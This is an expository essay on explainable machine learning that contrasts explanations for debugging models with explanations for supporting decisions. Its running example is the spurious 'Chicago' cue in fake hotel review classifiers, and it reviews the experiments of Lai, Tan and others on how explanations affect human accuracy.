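# Explanations for Debugging Machine Learning Models and Explanations for Supporting Decisions

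## Two uses of an explanation: repairing a model and making a decision

Explainable machine learning is research on ways to show people why a machine learning model produced a given output. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A developer gathers training data, which are cases with known right answers (labels), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match most of the labels. The developer can then run the model on cases whose labels nobody knows yet. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals to warn of dangerous infections, and websites to detect fake reviews. Many models contain millions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model rejected one applicant and accepted another.

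An explanation is information shown to a person about why a model produced an output, such as a set of highlighted words or a written reason. In model debugging, a developer wants explanations to help find faults in the model and then change it, retrain it or keep it out of use. In decision support, someone such as a doctor or a loan officer receives the model's output on a case and wants an explanation to help make the final decision, but cannot change the model. An explanation could help with both tasks, only one or neither, so evidence about one task is not enough to judge the other.

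### From word weights to highlights

One of the simplest models for sorting texts is a linear classifier on a "bag of words". It discards word order and grammar and keeps only a count of each word. Training gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, and to classify a new text the model adds up the weights of the words in it:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is the number of times word j occurs, wⱼ is its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose a positive score means "deceptive" and a negative score means "genuine". With b = 0 and invented weights, the four-word hotel review "Bigger than Chicago rooms" is scored as follows.

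| Word | Weight | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| bigger | −0.1 | faint green |
| than | 0.0 | none |
| Chicago | +0.9 | dark red |
| rooms | −0.3 | light green |
| **Score** | **+0.5** | **deceptive** |

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) took their highlights directly from the weights of a model that detects fake hotel reviews. The model was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin. In each review they took the ten words with the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and coloured them red for deceptive and green for genuine, with a darker shade for a larger weight. These are signed highlights, because the colour shows which label a word counts towards. Words outside the top ten also count towards the score but are not highlighted, and a red "Chicago" does not show why the word should be associated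 with deception.

Signed highlights are one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a field in a form) a weight for its part in a prediction. A linear classifier already contains these weights, but for a large neural network a separate procedure must compute them after training, so researchers call the result a post hoc explanation. The best-known procedures are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the input many times, records how the output changes, fits a small linear model to those records and presents its coefficients as the explanation. SHAP gives each feature its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of adding the features. Any such weight depends on a choice of comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that the "importance" of a feature usually means importance relative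 to some baseline input, such as an all-black image or an average row of a table.

A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, a risk that reading a linear classifier's weights directly avoids. But a linear model can still be hard to understand. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) reject the division of models into transparent ones and black boxes, arguing that a model with as few as ten parameters is already difficult to analyse. A bag-of-words classifier can have thousands of parameters.

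### Patterns that stop holding

"Chicago" has a large weight because the hotels in the training data were all in Chicago, and Lai and colleagues explain that people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places. The word is therefore a useful clue that a review of a Chicago hotel is deceptive. Suppose a real guest wrote "Bigger than Chicago rooms" about a hotel in New York. The word "than" marks Chicago as a point of comparison, but the model ignores word order, so it adds the same +0.9 as before and labels the honest review deceptive.

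A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in the wider task, is called a spurious pattern. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model detects a tennis racket whenever a person is in the photograph, because people and rackets tended to appear together in training. That link is obviously wrong. The "Chicago" link is harder to judge because it is partly reasonable. A vague mention of the city may well be a sign of invention, but the model is wrong to tie that idea to the name of one city.

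The harm appears when the data change, which is called distribution shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital updates its screening procedure and a laboratory value that the model relies on becomes rare. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, as it did for models of hospital occupancy when COVID-19 altered who came to hospital. A move from Chicago to New York probably involves both, because the word "Chicago" becomes rarer and its relationship to the outcome changes.

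Ordinary testing does not catch this. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. Those test cases are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same population as the training data, so a spurious pattern holds in them too and even raises the measured accuracy. To expose the pattern, developers need out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different population, and they often have none. Explanations are appealing in large part because a person who sees "Chicago" in dark red might notice the problem before the model is used on reviews from New York.

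### What the two readers can do

The two readers differ most plainly in the actions open to them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes this difference precise by treating each use as a decision problem, with a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world and a utility for each action in each state. In its example of decision support, a physician must choose whether to order a biopsy, and the unknown state is whether the patient has the disease. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering one scores a fixed value ε between 0 and 1 in either case. The physician should order the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε, and an explanation has value if it leads the physician to the correct choice more often.

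In their debugging example, the action is an entire model. The developer looks at test cases, predictions and explanations, then returns a changed model. The utility is the share of new cases that the changed model classifies correctly.

The same explanation can be much more useful for one of these problems than for the other. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient has a disease, but for the wrong reason. Discovering the bad reason doesn't help the physician with this patient, and may do harm if it leads the physician to reject the correct prediction. The same discovery could be very useful to the developer. Conversely, an explanation can show that the model has made an error on one very unusual patient. The physician can then override the output, but the developer may find nothing general to repair.

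Whether a model is better also depends on the population it is used on. If a developer removes the weight on "Chicago", accuracy on Chicago reviews may well fall, because the word was a real clue there. The repair helps only on reviews from elsewhere, so a developer who scores the new model on the old test set could easily conclude that the repair made the model worse.

A developer can also compare the explanations for hundreds of cases, sort the whole vocabulary by weight, and delete a word and run the model again. A decision-maker generally sees one case and one explanation at a time, often in a hurry. This makes even a striking pattern hard to recognise, because the word "Chicago" shown in red in one review seems to concern only that review.

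Developers and decision-makers also bring different knowledge. Developers know how they built the model and where the data came from, but may know little about medicine or hotels, and for decision-makers it is typically the other way round. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who sees both and already knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related, because it contains no new information about the case. No real reader knows this much, so an explanation can still help, but only by making up for something the reader does not know or cannot work out unaided, and this differs between a developer and a physician.

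In practice, developers have been the main readers of explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that most of the explanations in use went to machine learning engineers, who used them to check and debug their models. Decision-makers appeared less often, but one organisation showed feature attributions to loan officers and another showed them to content moderators judging malicious reviews. Organisations kept explanations in-house partly because the explanations could reflect spurious correlations. The interviews are several years old, and many of the organisations belonged to the same network, the Partnership on AI. More recently, the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) found that practitioners were adapting LIME and SHAP to show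 the features that matter most to their stakeholders, so the audience may be widening.

The fact that many developers use explanation tools does not prove that the tools are good at finding faults. According to *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), a survey-based study of software developers, popular tools seem to suit specific initial uses better than an open-ended search for faults, and experienced users may turn to them to confirm what they already suspect. Developers are therefore also at risk of relying too much on explanations.

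### Emulating and discovering

Lai and colleagues tie the two uses to where the right answers come from. In an emulating task, human judgment defines the right answers. People name the object in a photograph, for example, and the model learns to copy them. If a model appears to beat people at such a task, the usual conclusion is that it has fitted quirks of the dataset. In a discovering task, the right answer depends on events rather than human judgment, such as whether a defendant commits a crime while on bail or whether the author of a review stayed at the hotel. A model can pick up patterns in these tasks that people have never noticed, and it may be more accurate than they are.

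Lai and colleagues therefore conclude that explanations have a different role in each mode. In an emulating task, such as recognising a tennis racket, people need little help except with the large number of images, so explanations mainly help debug the model before it takes over the work. In a discovering task, people need help with the task itself, and an explanation might improve their decisions by teaching them something about it. A footnote adds that the two modes are the ends of a continuum. For expert radiologists, a model that copies them is only emulating, but a student could make discoveries by studying it.

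Some evidence fits the idea that explanations can help decisions more at the discovering end. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on detecting fake hotel reviews and one on judging whether product reviews were positive or negative. Judging the tone of a review lies near the emulating end, and the explanations there added almost nothing useful to what people had already worked out. Estimated changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. On the hotel reviews, where unaided people did poorly, accuracy rose by seven to ten points. However, the seven-point gain came from highlighting words at random, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come from the content of the explanations.

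The type of task does not fully determine how an explanation is used, because discovering models, including the fake-review detector, need debugging too. Lai and colleagues allow for this, hoping that people who understand a model's patterns will also recognise the spurious ones and correct for them on new data. But this is hard to reconcile with the hope that people will learn from the model. A reader has to accept some odd-looking patterns to learn from it and reject others as spurious, and the explanation highlights both in the same red.

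The conflict hardly arises in an emulating task, because the reader already knows that the racket should count and the player should not. In a discovering task the reader lacks that knowledge and needs some other reason to believe or doubt the pattern, perhaps a theory of why liars name the city. Bhatt and colleagues found in their interviews that organisations generally treated the judgment of domain experts as the implicit standard for a correct explanation. That seems fine for object recognition, but if a model is valuable only because it picks up patterns that experts miss, applying the standard could remove the discoveries along with the errors.

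### Other ways of drawing the line

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divide the field differently, into six situations in which people seek explanations: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making decisions with it, adapting its settings, learning about a domain, and auditing the model. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with experience in financial investment to rate twelve possible virtues of an explanation on a five-point scale. The experts' ratings depended on the situation but did not differ significantly by application area (such as lending, hiring or medicine).

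For improving a model, the experts rated faithfulness to the model highest, at 4.61, followed by stability, meaning similar explanations for similar cases, at 4.27. For decision support, faithfulness fell to 4.14 and stability to 3.83, while interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions, rose from 3.33 to 4.29. These differences support treating the two uses separately, but the ratings are opinions. The participants did not debug any models or decide any cases, and an explanation that people say they want may still fail to help them.

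Biecek and Samek prefer two categories of explanation to six, partly because two are easier to remember. Their RED explanations are for questioning a model. Developers and researchers read them, mostly during training, to explore data and find bugs, and they can be as technical as necessary. BLUE explanations are for the people who receive the model's output, mostly once the model is in use, and need to be simple. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

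The RED camp is close to model debugging. The BLUE camp matches decision support less closely, because its typical member is a bank customer or a patient who has no model to repair or decision to make, and who asks where a decision came from. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for unifying explanation methods, also treats the affected user as a separate audience, one who may ask what could change the outcome.

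Biecek and Samek also complain that reviewers expect user studies of every new method, including methods meant only for developers. They are right that a test on lay people is weak evidence of how well a tool works for engineers. It is less clear that the field has too many user studies. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to survey papers and found a user study in about 11 percent of the relevant papers at three leading machine learning conferences, and in just under 20 percent at a vision and a language conference. And testing a claim that a method helps developers notice faults requires observing developers as they use it.

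Chen and colleagues consider even "debugging" too broad a category to test. They compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray shows a broken bone and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient. A researcher should therefore start from a precise use case. In the tennis example, "debug the model" narrows to "detect spurious correlations" and then to "detect reliance on an object that usually appears together with the target". Reliance on an object that rarely appears with the target would be a different problem, and probably a harder one, because so few images contain both. The researcher should choose a method and test whether it does that one job only after defining the use case this narrowly and checking that a simpler diagnostic would not suffice. This standard is demanding, but it seems right for the "Chicago"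 fault, where the question is whether a certain kind of person notices a certain kind of pattern.

### Where the two uses meet

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a distinction similar to the one between debugging and decision support. They separate actions that change a model's output, which mostly fall to people with access to its internals, from actions that change what people do with that output, such as when they trust or override it. They also stress that these groups talk to each other, and that a clinician's complaint about unreliable explanations may reveal a fault to engineers. One person may also do both jobs. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) predicts that some experts will use one kind of explanation to validate a model and another to fit its output into their decisions.

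A doctor who sees that a model has based its warning on something irrelevant can disregard the warning, which helps the current patient, or report the fault, which may help later ones. Only the report can help debug the model, and only if someone with access to the model acts on it.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported that there were too many. The pause came within about four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the same model's alerts at 24 hospitals. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Alerts per day rose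 by 43 percent, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

The nurses used the model, and their reports led the university to withhold it, which is a debugging outcome. They complained about the number of alerts, which a ward can notice without an explanation of any single alert. The nurses could not establish the cause. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Finding out whether the model was faulty or the ward had more very ill patients requires comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients, and perhaps looking inside the model as well.

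## Fake hotel reviews and the word "Chicago"

A website that accepts reviews from anyone has no record of which ones are fake, whereas a hospital can eventually compare an alert with what happened to the patient. A well-written fake also looks like an honest review, so researchers need reviews they know are fake to train a detector. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid people to write them.

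### Genuine and invented reviews

Ott and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to write the fake reviews. Each writer received the name and website of one of the 20 most-reviewed hotels in Chicago, and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake review that was favourable and sounded realistic. Writers could submit only one review each and earned a dollar for it. They took eight minutes on average, and within about two weeks Ott and colleagues had 400 reviews, 20 for each hotel.

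For the genuine reviews, the team started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They dropped reviews that were below five stars, very short, not in English or by first-time authors, whom they thought more likely to post fakes. From the 2,124 that remained, they picked 400 with about the same spread of lengths as the invented ones. Because some fakes could still have remained, the team repeated the analysis with reviews from Hotels.com, where only people who booked through the site can post, according to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) later added negative reviews using a similar method, and the combined collection has 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews of 20 Chicago hotels.

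People are bad at telling real reviews from invented ones. Three student volunteers each judged 160 of the original reviews, half of them invented, and were right on 62, 57 and 53 percent. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12 percent of the reviews deceptive. Linear classifiers did far better, with 88.4 percent accuracy using only word counts and 89.8 percent for the best one, which added word pairs and psychological word categories. Ott and colleagues made the test harder than usual by setting aside all the reviews of four hotels at a time, so that each classifier was tested only on hotels absent from its training data, although all the hotels were in Chicago.

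The labels in this discovering task record which group wrote each review, so they don't isolate lying. Crowd workers wrote the invented reviews for a dollar, and regular TripAdvisor users wrote the genuine ones, so a classifier can gain accuracy from any writing habit that differs between the two groups. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the task may differ from malicious deception.

### Why "Chicago" has so much weight

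In the best classifier, "chicago" is the strongest sign of a deceptive review, followed by words such as "my", "luxury", "business", "vacation" and "husband". The strongest signs of a genuine review include "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". Ott and colleagues connect these signs of a genuine review to earlier findings that liars have trouble inventing spatial detail. Someone who has only seen the hotel's website can't remember where the bathroom was, as a guest would, but can still write about an anniversary, a husband and a trip to Chicago.

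The two sample reviews that open their paper, both praising the same hotel, illustrate this. The genuine one calls it "The James", mentions that the sights are within walking distance and never names the city. The invented one uses "Chicago" three times, twice as part of the hotel's full name. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests another reason for the large weight on "Chicago", besides the vagueness of an imagined stay. The writers of the fakes had just received the hotel's name and website, and some may have copied the official name, which a guest would shorten. In that case, part of the cue comes from how the researchers collected the fakes, and it might be weaker in fake reviews outside the study, even those of Chicago hotels.

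Either way, the word is "chicago" only because the team chose hotels in that city. If they had picked 20 hotels in Boston, "boston" would presumably head the list. In a Cornell University news release, Steele (2011) reported Ott's caution that the work so far applied only to reviews of Chicago hotels.

### Showing people the prediction

People do little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) measured how much a more accurate model could help them. They trained a linear support vector machine on word counts from a random 80 percent of the 1,600 reviews and tested it on the other 320, where it was right 87 percent of the time. They then recruited crowd workers to judge the test reviews and gave different groups different amounts of help. Each group had 80 people, each person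 judged 20 reviews, and each test review received five judgments per group.

Some groups saw an explanation without the prediction. In one version, which Lai and Tan call a heatmap, the ten words with the largest weights appeared in shades of blue, darker for larger weights. They used a single colour because showing which label each word counted towards would have revealed the prediction, and they wanted to test the explanation alone. The heatmap and a plainer version with uniform highlights raised accuracy slightly above that of unaided participants, while showing two similar reviews with their true labels had no statistically significant effect. Lai and Tan suspect that the small gain came from the three practice reviews at the start, one of which was deceptive and had "my" highlighted many times. One participant reported looking for the same pattern in the test.

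Groups that saw the prediction did better, as these figures from Lai and Tan show.

| Help given with each review | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Predicted label and the statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |
| Model alone | 87.0 |

No group came near the model's accuracy, even though adding the heatmap to the label raised participants' accuracy by more than ten points, which looks like strong evidence that explanations help people decide. Participants could have expected to score 87 percent by copying every prediction, so they lost accuracy whenever they overruled the model, unless they could tell when it was wrong.

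*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses these data together with nine other datasets. A simple accuracy figure combines how well people distinguish right advice from wrong with how willing they are to take advice at all, and the paper measures the two separately. Both were low on the hotel reviews. People would have been considerably more accurate if they had taken more of the advice, even without getting better at judging it. The paper also calculates the accuracy of a procedure in which one person and the model judge each review separately and a second person breaks any tie, with neither person seeing a prediction or an explanation. People who saw the label and the heatmap were only about four percentage points more accurate than this procedure, even though its tie-breakers were almost guessing.

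Participants had little at stake. Lai and Tan paid them five cents per review, plus two cents for each correct answer. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) rates the risk of the real task as low too, since the likely harm is a night in a disappointing hotel. A doctor or a judge might read both the case and the explanation more closely.

### Real and random highlights

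To find out whether the content of the heatmap mattered, Lai and Tan showed another group the predicted label with the same number of highlighted words, chosen at random. They measured how often participants gave the same answer as the model, which they call trust. Trust was 73.4 percent with random highlights, significantly higher than with the label alone, and 78.7 percent with the real heatmap.

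The 5.3-point difference between real and random highlights is statistically significant, and Lai and Tan take it as a sign that people can get useful information from the weights. That seems right, since participants must have responded to something in the words. But agreement is a poor measure of understanding. When a model is right 87 percent of the time, anything that makes people agree with it more often will also make them more accurate.

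A short calculation shows how far agreement alone can go. Suppose participants agree with the model on a share t of the reviews, and do so equally often whether it is right or wrong. If the model's accuracy is a, theirs is

accuracy = a·t + (1 − a)(1 − t)

The first term covers right predictions that they accept, and the second covers wrong predictions that they reject. With a = 0.87 and t = 0.787, the sum is 0.685 + 0.028, or about 71.2 percent. The actual figure was 72.5 percent, so any skill at telling right predictions from wrong ones could account for only about one point.

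By an estimate from the same two published figures, people who saw the real heatmap accepted about 79 percent of the model's right predictions and about 74 percent of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan tested for such a gap in all five groups that saw a label. It was statistically significant for the group that saw the accuracy statement and the group that saw random highlights, but not for the group that saw the real heatmap. The test was weak because only about 210 of each group's 1,600 judgments concerned a wrong prediction. There is still no sign that real highlights helped people catch errors. They seem to have made both right and wrong predictions more persuasive.

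Accuracy figures had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told other groups, falsely, that the model was about 70, 60 or 50 percent accurate. Even the 50 percent group, whose figure was no better than chance, did significantly better than people who had no accuracy statement, because they followed the model more. The effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", which lowered agreement with the model by about ten points and participants' accuracy by about seven. Participants apparently took a percentage as a recommendation unless the statement explained what it meant.

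### Teaching people the patterns first

These results may be due to nobody having taught the participants what the highlighted words meant. In the 2020 study that supplied the "Chicago" example, Lai and colleagues built short tutorials and tested them in three experiments with 480 crowd workers each. They used the same reviews and again split them at random. Their linear support vector machine classified 86.3 percent of the test reviews correctly.

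Lai and colleagues made two kinds of tutorial. The first was a list of six guidelines from the research literature, which said, for example, that invented reviews dwell on things outside the hotel and genuine ones are more specific about space. The list does not mention city names. The second was a series of ten training reviews. The participant guessed whether each review was genuine, then saw the true label, the model's prediction and signed highlights, with a sentence listing the red words and the green ones. The researchers chose the ten reviews either at random or with one of two algorithms. SP-LIME picks examples that together cover as many important words as possible. The other algorithm, their own, uses spaced repetition, an idea from research on learning, and favours important words that recur after a gap of at least three examples.

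In the first experiment, participants had no help during the test. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60 percent of the time, somewhat more often than those who had not, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for the randomly chosen examples. Neither algorithm for choosing examples did better than choosing them at random. Two of the 480 participants outscored the model on their 20 reviews. Despite the small improvement in scores, 74 percent of those who took a tutorial called it useful, as did about 90 percent of those whose tutorial combined guidelines with examples.

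In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and the groups then received different amounts of live help. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference. Signed highlights raised accuracy to about 70 percent. Adding the predicted label, then the guidelines, then a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly improve on signed highlights alone. Of the 320 participants who saw signed highlights, with or without these additions, 26 outscored the model. The best group did no better than Lai and Tan's best group had done without a proper tutorial. Lai and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps people reach the same accuracy with less live help, and so keep more control over the decision.

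The third experiment compared the linear model with BERT, a large neural network for text that classified 90.9 percent of the test reviews correctly. Participants saw highlights from one of three sources: the linear model's weights, a LIME approximation of BERT, or BERT's attention values, which control how much the network draws on each word. Half of the participants took a tutorial first, which helped with every source. The linear model's highlights led to the most accurate decisions, even though BERT is the better detector. LIME's highlights came second and attention's came last.

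Lai and colleagues read this as a trade-off between a model's complexity and how well people can interpret it. Part of the difference has a simpler cause, which is that attention values are never negative, so their highlights could have only one colour. The second experiment had already shown that such highlights do not help. The comparison between the linear model and LIME is fairer because both used red and green highlights.

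### "Chicago is deceptive"

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students, most of them in computer science, think aloud as they worked through the tutorials and the test, and interviewed them afterwards. All 12 who had seen examples with highlights were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. Some made up reasons to help them remember the words. One complained that they couldn't find "a rhyme or reason" for the choices.

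Seven of the 12 participants resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. The participant who could find no reason recited during the test, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." This summarises the model's weights accurately and is useful on reviews of Chicago hotels, but it gives the participant no way to know when to stop applying it.

Other participants did better, and some who had seen only examples came up with ideas close to the guidelines. One judged a review deceptive because it "didn't have anything specific to offer", which is close to the reason the city's name is a clue. Another decided that no real guest would take the time to write more than five lines, but nothing in the tutorial supported this. All eight participants who had read the guidelines remembered and applied a few, but those asked said there were too many to keep in mind.

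Sixteen engineering students are a small and unusual sample. They probably knew more about machine learning than most people who will use a fake-review detector, which makes their confusion more informative. Crowd workers in the later experiments made similar comments. The highlights showed people which words mattered to the model, and they wanted to know why those words mattered.

### Colours that give away the answer

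Signed highlights had a large effect in the second experiment, perhaps because the colours helped people apply what they had learned in the tutorial, or perhaps because people inferred the model's prediction from the colours and followed it.

The second explanation is easy to underestimate because the screen did not show a predicted label, but signed highlights display the ten largest weights that the linear model adds up. In Lai and colleagues' example, which begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", seven different words are red and three are green. A reader can count the colours and guess that the model predicted "deceptive" without knowing anything about hotels or lying. Lai and Tan had left out the signs a year earlier for this reason.

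The results fit this account well. Single-colour highlights, which show the same words without the direction, did not help. Signed highlights helped a great deal, and adding the predicted label did not significantly improve performance further, which is expected if most participants had already worked out the label. In the first experiment, when participants had only the tutorial to rely on, they scored about 60 percent. The third experiment can be read the same way. The linear model's colours come directly from the sum that produces its prediction, whereas LIME only approximates BERT, so counting colours may be a less reliable guide to what BERT predicts.

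Participants may still have learned something real. In the second experiment they followed correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But the design cannot separate that ability from colour-counting. The claim about control also remains in doubt, because someone who works out the prediction from red and green words and then adopts it has no more control over the decision than someone who reads the label.

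The difference is crucial for this fault because a person who follows the colours will repeat the model's mistake on "Bigger than Chicago rooms".

### A tutorial without mistakes

The model had classified all the tutorial examples correctly, according to a footnote in the paper. Lai and colleagues did not plan this. The examples came from the training data, where a model is usually more accurate than on new cases. Participants therefore learned about "Chicago" only from reviews the model had classified correctly, and never saw an honest review that it had labelled fake. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their discussion, writing that tutorials should point out a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

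In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested the obvious remedy, which is to show people some mistakes. They used the same reviews and guidelines, with 234 participants. Everyone judged ten reviews, first alone and then with BERT's prediction and signed LIME highlights, and later judged another ten in the same way. The predictions were wrong on two reviews in each set, but participants did not know this. Between the two sets, three of the four groups did what He and colleagues call a debugging exercise. They went through eight reviews, four of them with wrong predictions, decided whether the model was right, and corrected any highlight that seemed to have the wrong colour or strength. After each review they learned the true answer and which highlights they had missed. For one review, they were told that "Monaco", apparently part of a hotel's name, should have been marked neutral,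 not deceptive.

The exercise trained decision-makers and left the model unchanged, so it was not model debugging in the usual sense. It did not have the effect He and colleagues had hoped for. Average accuracy in the three groups fell from 67 to 63 percent. When participants started with a wrong answer and the model disagreed, they switched to the right one 38 percent of the time before the exercise and 30 percent afterwards. They became no better at keeping a right answer when the model's prediction was wrong, doing so 64 percent of the time before and 61 percent afterwards. They had underestimated the model from the start, guessing that it was right on about six reviews in ten.

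He and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses early left a bad impression, but the evidence for that is weak. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and the change from the first set to the second did not differ significantly between the four groups, so fatigue could account for some of the fall. It is better supported that seeing four mistakes, with corrections, did not teach people to recognise the next one. The mistakes came from reviews of Chicago hotels and did not all illustrate one faulty pattern, so participants could learn from them that the model errs, but could hardly learn that it errs when "Chicago" is used as a comparison.

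### The New York conjecture

Lai and colleagues discuss the New York hotel at the end of their paper as an example of a mistake that people might correct if they had a theory of why the pattern holds. They also expect people to be more useful in this way when the test data differ from the training data. They word both claims cautiously and had no results to support them, since none of the 1,440 people in their three experiments judged a review of a hotel outside Chicago.

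Their design could not have produced such a result. The random split put about 64 reviews of each hotel in the training data and about 16 in the test, so both covered the same hotels, and "Chicago" was as good a clue in the test as in training. A participant who saw through the pattern and ignored it would therefore have been less accurate and received a smaller bonus, which was five cents per correct answer. Only reviews from other cities can show whether the cue fails there and whether participants notice.

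The interviews provide some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. To treat the comparison in "Bigger than Chicago rooms" as an exception, a reader needs some idea of why "Chicago" counts as deceptive, and the seven students who memorised words or matched patterns were unlikely to work that out.

According to one of the guidelines, genuine reviews are more specific about space, and a comparison of room sizes is the kind of detail a real guest would give. A reader who had learned that guideline would have reason to overrule the red highlight, while a reader who had learned that "Chicago is deceptive" would take the highlight as confirmation.

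## The "Chicago" cue in reviews from other cities

A fake-review classifier that relies on the word "Chicago" as its strongest clue that a review is fake can make two kinds of mistakes on reviews from other cities. Someone who invents a stay at a New York hotel has no reason to mention Chicago and will probably name New York instead, so the classifier may pass the review as genuine. A real guest in New York may mention Chicago as a comparison, which can lead the classifier to flag an honest review as fake.

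### One weight, two kinds of error

A few invented weights show how both errors arise. Suppose a linear classifier trained on Chicago reviews gives "Chicago" a weight of +0.9, "luxury" +0.3, "bigger" −0.1, "rooms" −0.3 and "location" −0.5. Every other word has a weight of zero, including "York", which rarely appeared in training. As before, a positive score means "deceptive".

| Review | Truth | Sum | Score | Output |
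|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury in Chicago, great location | invented | 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.5 | +0.7 | deceptive |
| Luxury in New York, great location | invented | 0.3 − 0.5 | −0.2 | genuine (missed fake) |
| Bigger than Boston rooms | genuine | −0.1 − 0.3 | −0.4 | genuine |
| Bigger than Chicago rooms | genuine | −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.3 | +0.5 | deceptive (false alarm) |

Let r be the sum of a review's other weights. "Chicago" changes the label only when r is negative and r + 0.9 is positive, that is, when

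−0.9 < r < 0

Outside this range, the other words determine the classification. If the New York guest had added "small bathroom", with weights of −0.3 and −0.4, r would be −1.1 and the total −0.2, so the classifier would get the review right despite "Chicago". A classifier can also catch a fake review that doesn't name the city. In the invented review that Lai and colleagues used to demonstrate their highlights, "my", "I" and "will" were red as well as "Chicago", so their classifier might well have caught the same review with "New York" in it instead.

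A classifier trained on Chicago reviews will probably miss many more fakes in other cities without accusing many more honest guests. Almost every fake review of a New York hotel will lack the word "Chicago", and few guests in New York will compare their room with one in Chicago. Deleting the weight on "Chicago" would be a poor fix, because it would prevent the rare false alarm but leave the New York fake's score at −0.2.

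### A narrow word for a wider habit

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, give two reasons why a word that predicts well can look absurd. The training data may contain an accident, such as a word occurring mostly in one class. Or the word may reflect something real that nobody would guess from the word alone. For example, "fit" predicts a negative review of a car product, because buyers expect parts to fit and mention it mainly when they don't.

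Qu and colleagues mention "Chicago" as a puzzling cue, and they restrict their own study to cues that still work on test data. "Chicago" meets that condition when the test reviews are about Chicago hotels, but not when they are about New York hotels. The choice of city was an accident of data collection, but people who write deceptive reviews may really tend to name the city. If they do, other city names should be signs of deception in reviews of hotels in those cities.

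Two of these three researchers and a new colleague checked this in work first posted in November 2025. They trained a classifier on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, from a collection that Li, Ott and Cardie (2013) introduced in *Identifying Manipulated Offerings on Review Portals*. City names were again among the strongest signs of a fake. So the link between "Chicago" and deception is spurious for hotel reviews in general, but naming the hotel's own city is linked to deception in at least four cities.

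Finding the same pattern in four cities is weaker evidence than it seems if researchers collected all the fakes in the same way. *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Li, Ott and colleagues, 2014) used crowd workers' fakes from both the Chicago collection and the later one. Workers who have just read a hotel's name and website may repeat the city's name, whether the hotel is in Chicago or Houston. The agreement between cities shows that the habit does not depend on Chicago, but the habit may still depend on paying strangers to imagine a stay.

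Li and colleagues also asked 14 employees of seven hotels to each write ten fake positive reviews of their own hotel and ten fake negative reviews of its biggest local competitor. The positive reviews contained plenty of spatial detail, like genuine reviews and unlike the crowd workers' fakes. The negative reviews lacked it, presumably because the employees had never stayed at the competitor. Li and colleagues do not report whether the employees named the city.

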